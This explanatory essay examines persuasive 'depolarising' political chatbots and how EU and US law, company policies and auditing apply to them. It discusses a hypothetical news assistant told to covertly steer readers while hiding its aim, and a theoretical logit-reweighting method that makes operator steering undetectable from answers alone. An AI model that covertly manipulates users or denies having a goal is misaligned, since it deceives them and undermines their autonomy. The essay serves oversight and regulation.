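If disclosing a chatbot's target position halves its effect, an operator has a reason not to disclose it, so disclosure may have to be required. Walter suggests that Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, schools and charities could offer depolarising chatbots. Lira Luttges and colleagues propose short conversations with a simulated opponent inside news apps, social media platforms or civic engagement tools. The researchers chose the target position or the opponent's party in their experiments, but someone else would make that choice in a product.

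A public agency would be an awkward choice to run a chatbot with a target position. Walter's target on Ukraine was to keep aid at its current level, which is by definition existing government policy. An agency that adopted this target would be telling every citizen who disagreed with the policy that it was best. By contrast, German civic educators have long worked by the Beutelsbach consensus of 1976, under which teachers should not overwhelm pupils with desirable opinions and should present politically controversial issues as controversial. A chatbot that questions users or sets out both sides could meet this standard, but one with a target position would struggle to. A board drawn from several parties could choose the target instead, though it would still be choosing a political position for other people. In a news app, editors or owners would choose the target, and readers might mistake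 the chatbot for a neutral help function.

### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans a few uses of AI outright, and Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission reads it. They are non-binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) points out, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The ban applies only when all four of these conditions hold:

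1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

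Suppose a news app adds an assistant that answers questions about the war in Ukraine. Its system prompt instructs it to steer readers toward supporting aid at its current level and to hide this aim. Readers know they are talking to an AI system. The assistant clearly meets the first condition, which applies to both the company that supplies a system and the publisher that uses it.

It probably meets the second as well. The Commission counts a technique as purposefully manipulative if its design or objective aim is to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, even if nobody intends harm. The ban can also cover a system that unintentionally learned manipulative behaviour in training. The Commission gives misdirection as an example of a subliminal technique, where a system draws attention to some content so that people miss other content. An assistant that mentions only the arguments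 for its target comes close to this, and it would be deceptive if it also claimed to have no aim.

The third condition is harder to judge. The European Commission requires more than a minor influence, but it counts influence on how people form opinions and beliefs. It also thinks that an informed decision requires knowing how the AI system might affect one's behaviour, which these readers don't know. An authority could estimate the impairment by testing the assistant with and without disclosure, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did with their campaign chatbot. But Article 5 requires a decision, and a changed survey answer may not count as one. Signing a petition would count, and chatbots have persuaded people to do that.

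The publisher would most likely not break the rule, because the fourth condition requires significant harm. The Commission interprets this as a serious effect on people's physical or psychological health or their financial interests, which wider harm to society may compound. A reader persuaded to support the current level of aid has not suffered such an effect. The Commission also treats short-lived, reversible effects as less significant, and most persuasion fades. Harm to other people also counts, and Ukrainians might suffer if enough voters turned against increasing aid, but an authority would have to show that the assistant was reasonably likely to cause that harm.

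One manipulative system that the Commission considers lawful under Article 5 is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Any discomfort is temporary and outweighed by the benefit to their health. A publisher could draw only a weak analogy between this benefit and the benefit of moderation to readers, because most smokers would agree that quitting is good for them, while readers disagree about the merit of the midpoint. But the publisher doesn't have to prove any benefit, because the ban applies only if there is significant harm.

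Many small effects may not add up to a violation either. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, worries about influence that is negligible for each person but large across a population. If an assistant with ten million users changed the vote of one user in a hundred, it would change 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. The Commission considers how many people a system harms, but says the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant". On that reading, a system could change an election result without causing anyone the kind of harm that Article 5 requires.

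The same design would be riskier on other topics. A chatbot that moved parents toward the midpoint between giving a child every recommended vaccine and giving none would lead some of them to skip vaccines, and children could become seriously ill.

Some influence is thus neither the persuasion that the Commission approves of nor the manipulation that the Act bans. The Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about the system's objectives, accurate and respectful of people's freedom to choose. It would even accept subliminal techniques in a language-learning app if users understood them and freely agreed to them. The covert news assistant falls short of the Commission's standard but is probably still legal under Article 5. Other EU laws might apply, for example if the assistant profiled readers without a proper legal basis.

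Operators who break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Commission cites these penalties as one reason to interpret the ban narrowly. Each member state decides how far the fines apply to its own public authorities, so the civic education agency might not be fined for conduct that would cost a publisher millions of euros.

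### The duty to disclose, and who enforces it

Article 50 of the AI Act contains a simpler duty that doesn't depend on harm. Providers must design AI systems so that people interacting with them are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left it unchanged. The amendments gave providers of systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content. They also added bans on sexual imagery to Article 5 but didn't change its ban on manipulation.

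The duty to disclose would prohibit a product from posing as a human, as the Reddit accounts did. It wouldn't require the news assistant to reveal its target position, or even that it had one. In the experiments described earlier, a label that disclosed only the use of AI did not reduce persuasion.

The Act will impose stricter duties, including risk management and human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended to influence how people vote. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for this category from August 2026 to December 2027. A chatbot that argues about aid or immigration without mentioning an election may fall outside the category.

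The amendments also clarify who supervises whom. The AI Office is part of the European Commission.

| Who runs the chatbot | Main supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A publisher or national agency using another company's model | National authority |
| A company using a model it developed itself | AI Office, with some exceptions |
| A very large online platform, as part of its own service | European Commission |
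| An EU institution | European Data Protection Supervisor |

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority, but users of a covert chatbot may never suspect one. If the AI Office is responsible for the case, a national authority can ask it to act. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will, by which time an election campaign could be over.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, including risks to civic discourse and elections, and to submit to independent audits. These assessments and audits may be a better way to examine a slanted political chatbot than Article 5 of the AI Act, since nobody has to show that a particular user was harmed.

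### American rules and company policies

The US has taken a narrower approach. California's bot law, as passed in 2018, made it illegal to hide that an online account was automated in order to deceive people into buying something or to influence their vote. A chatbot that was labelled as AI could still conceal which position it was designed to promote, and the law might not cover a chatbot designed only to change opinions on immigration.

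In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing material such as the system prompt. A depolarising chatbot with a hidden target would fit badly with these principles, but they apply only to government purchasing and don't bind newspapers, campaigns or social media companies. They probably don't cover the Library of Congress either, because it belongs to the legislative branch.

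Companies that supply models set their own limits on customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 banned political campaigning and lobbying. A month earlier, Anthropic had replaced a broad ban on campaign material with narrower bans on deceiving voters, disrupting democratic processes and targeting voters. A depolarising chatbot supports no candidate, so it is unclear whether either policy would prohibit it, unless it lied about its purpose. The companies can also change these policies at any time, and may have done so since.

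AI companies' published tests suggest that their models show little political bias. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT answers showed signs of it. Leading models also did well on Anthropic's test of matched requests, but Phan and colleagues found the same models much less even-handed in their rhetoric. These results can all be correct, because OpenAI's estimate covers everyday use, most of which has nothing to do with politics, while Phan and colleagues deliberately asked for one-sided answers on divisive subjects. None of the tests measured how a model behaves once a customer has given it a political target.

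### Where a slant comes from

Someone who receives a slanted answer cannot tell whether the slant came from the model's training, the operator's instructions, documents the system looked up or the wording of their own question. The remedy depends on the source. An operator such as a publisher can delete a sentence from its system prompt, but only the developer can retrain the model, and until then every other publisher using it may spread the same slant.

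Camargo calls this the inference attribution problem, and shows that collecting more answers may not solve it. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and an operator can alter these probabilities before the system picks a word. To simplify, suppose a model describes a new regulation as protecting consumers half the time and as burdening businesses half the time. An operator who prefers the first description multiplies its probability by 1.6 and the other by 0.4, producing a split of 80 to 20. Another company's model has the same split from its training, and the company doesn't alter it. The two systems give each description at the same rate, so no test of the answers alone can distinguish them.

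The same method works for any mixture of answers. If the model gives a word probability P and the operator wants Q, multiplying by Q/P produces exactly Q, provided that P isn't zero. Camargo's argument is theoretical and is not evidence that any major company secretly steers its models in this way. It also applies only to people who see nothing except the answers. An authority that can demand a company's documents would find such steering much easier to detect.

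Outside researchers can still narrow down the possible causes. They can rule out the user's wording by repeating the question in neutral terms and in each side's vocabulary. They can isolate the effect of past conversations by switching memory on and off, as the Princeton audit did. To find out what a publisher has added, they could put the same questions to its chatbot and to the underlying model without the publisher's instructions. A consistent difference would point to the publisher's prompt, documents or settings. This test requires access to the same version of the model, and it would miss any hidden instructions from the developer that affect both systems. The finding can also quickly become outdated, because an operator can change its instructions overnight without renaming the chatbot.

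### Checks on a depolarising chatbot

The easiest check is to publish the system prompt and the target position. Walter hid the prompt from participants during the experiment but printed it in an appendix. It listed different arguments for people who wanted less aid and people who wanted more. The chatbot could tell the first group that Americans have a moral duty to help Ukrainians, and the second that the moral duty was now to guide the war toward a negotiated peace. Another argument on the second list suggested that Ukraine might have to give up some territory, which goes well beyond keeping aid at its current level. A participant would normally have heard arguments from only one list, and so could not have noticed the contrast.

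A published prompt is useful only if the chatbot is running it. Camargo proposes running chatbots on secure hardware that issues a signed digital fingerprint of the model, its instructions and its settings. If an operator switched the target position a week before an election, the fingerprint would change and an auditor would know to investigate. People would still have to decide whether the instructions were fair.

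Auditors also need to test the chatbot's behaviour, because its prompt doesn't determine its output. If a chatbot argues users toward the middle, auditors should check the accuracy of its left-leaning and right-leaning arguments separately, given the imbalance that Lin and colleagues found. This need not be expensive. If 80% of the claims in one direction were accurate and 70% in the other, a sample of about 300 claims from each would reveal the difference roughly four times out of five. The sample should be somewhat larger if many claims come from the same conversations. If the chatbot simulates an opponent, auditors should compare its responses with surveys of real party members. The operator shouldn't choose which conversations the auditors see.

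Making the chatbot opt-in would prevent the most objectionable uses. A reader who presses a button labelled "Challenge my view on aid to Ukraine" has asked for an argument, unlike someone who only wanted to know when Congress would vote. The button could also state which position the chatbot will argue for. But people who dislike hearing the other side are presumably the least likely to press it, which would limit the chatbot's reach. Results from paid participants may therefore overstate what an opt-in chatbot would achieve.

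Operators should keep measuring the effects after launch, including unintended ones such as the increased support for undemocratic practices in the megastudy. They also need a comparison group. In Walter's experiment, a few people moved away from the midpoint after talking to the depolarising chatbot. This might have looked like harm without a control group, but a slightly larger share of the control group did the same. An operator could first offer some volunteers a conversation on an unrelated subject and compare the two groups before giving everyone access. The data would include people's political opinions, so the operator should collect as little as possible and decide in advance which results would lead it to shut the chatbot down.

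Users also need a reliable way to stop. Walter's prompt told the chatbot to end the conversation only once the participant was convinced, so an operator can't rely on the model to decide when to stop. A button outside the conversation could switch off the persuasion and delete the user's stated opinions, while still letting them ask ordinary questions about the news.
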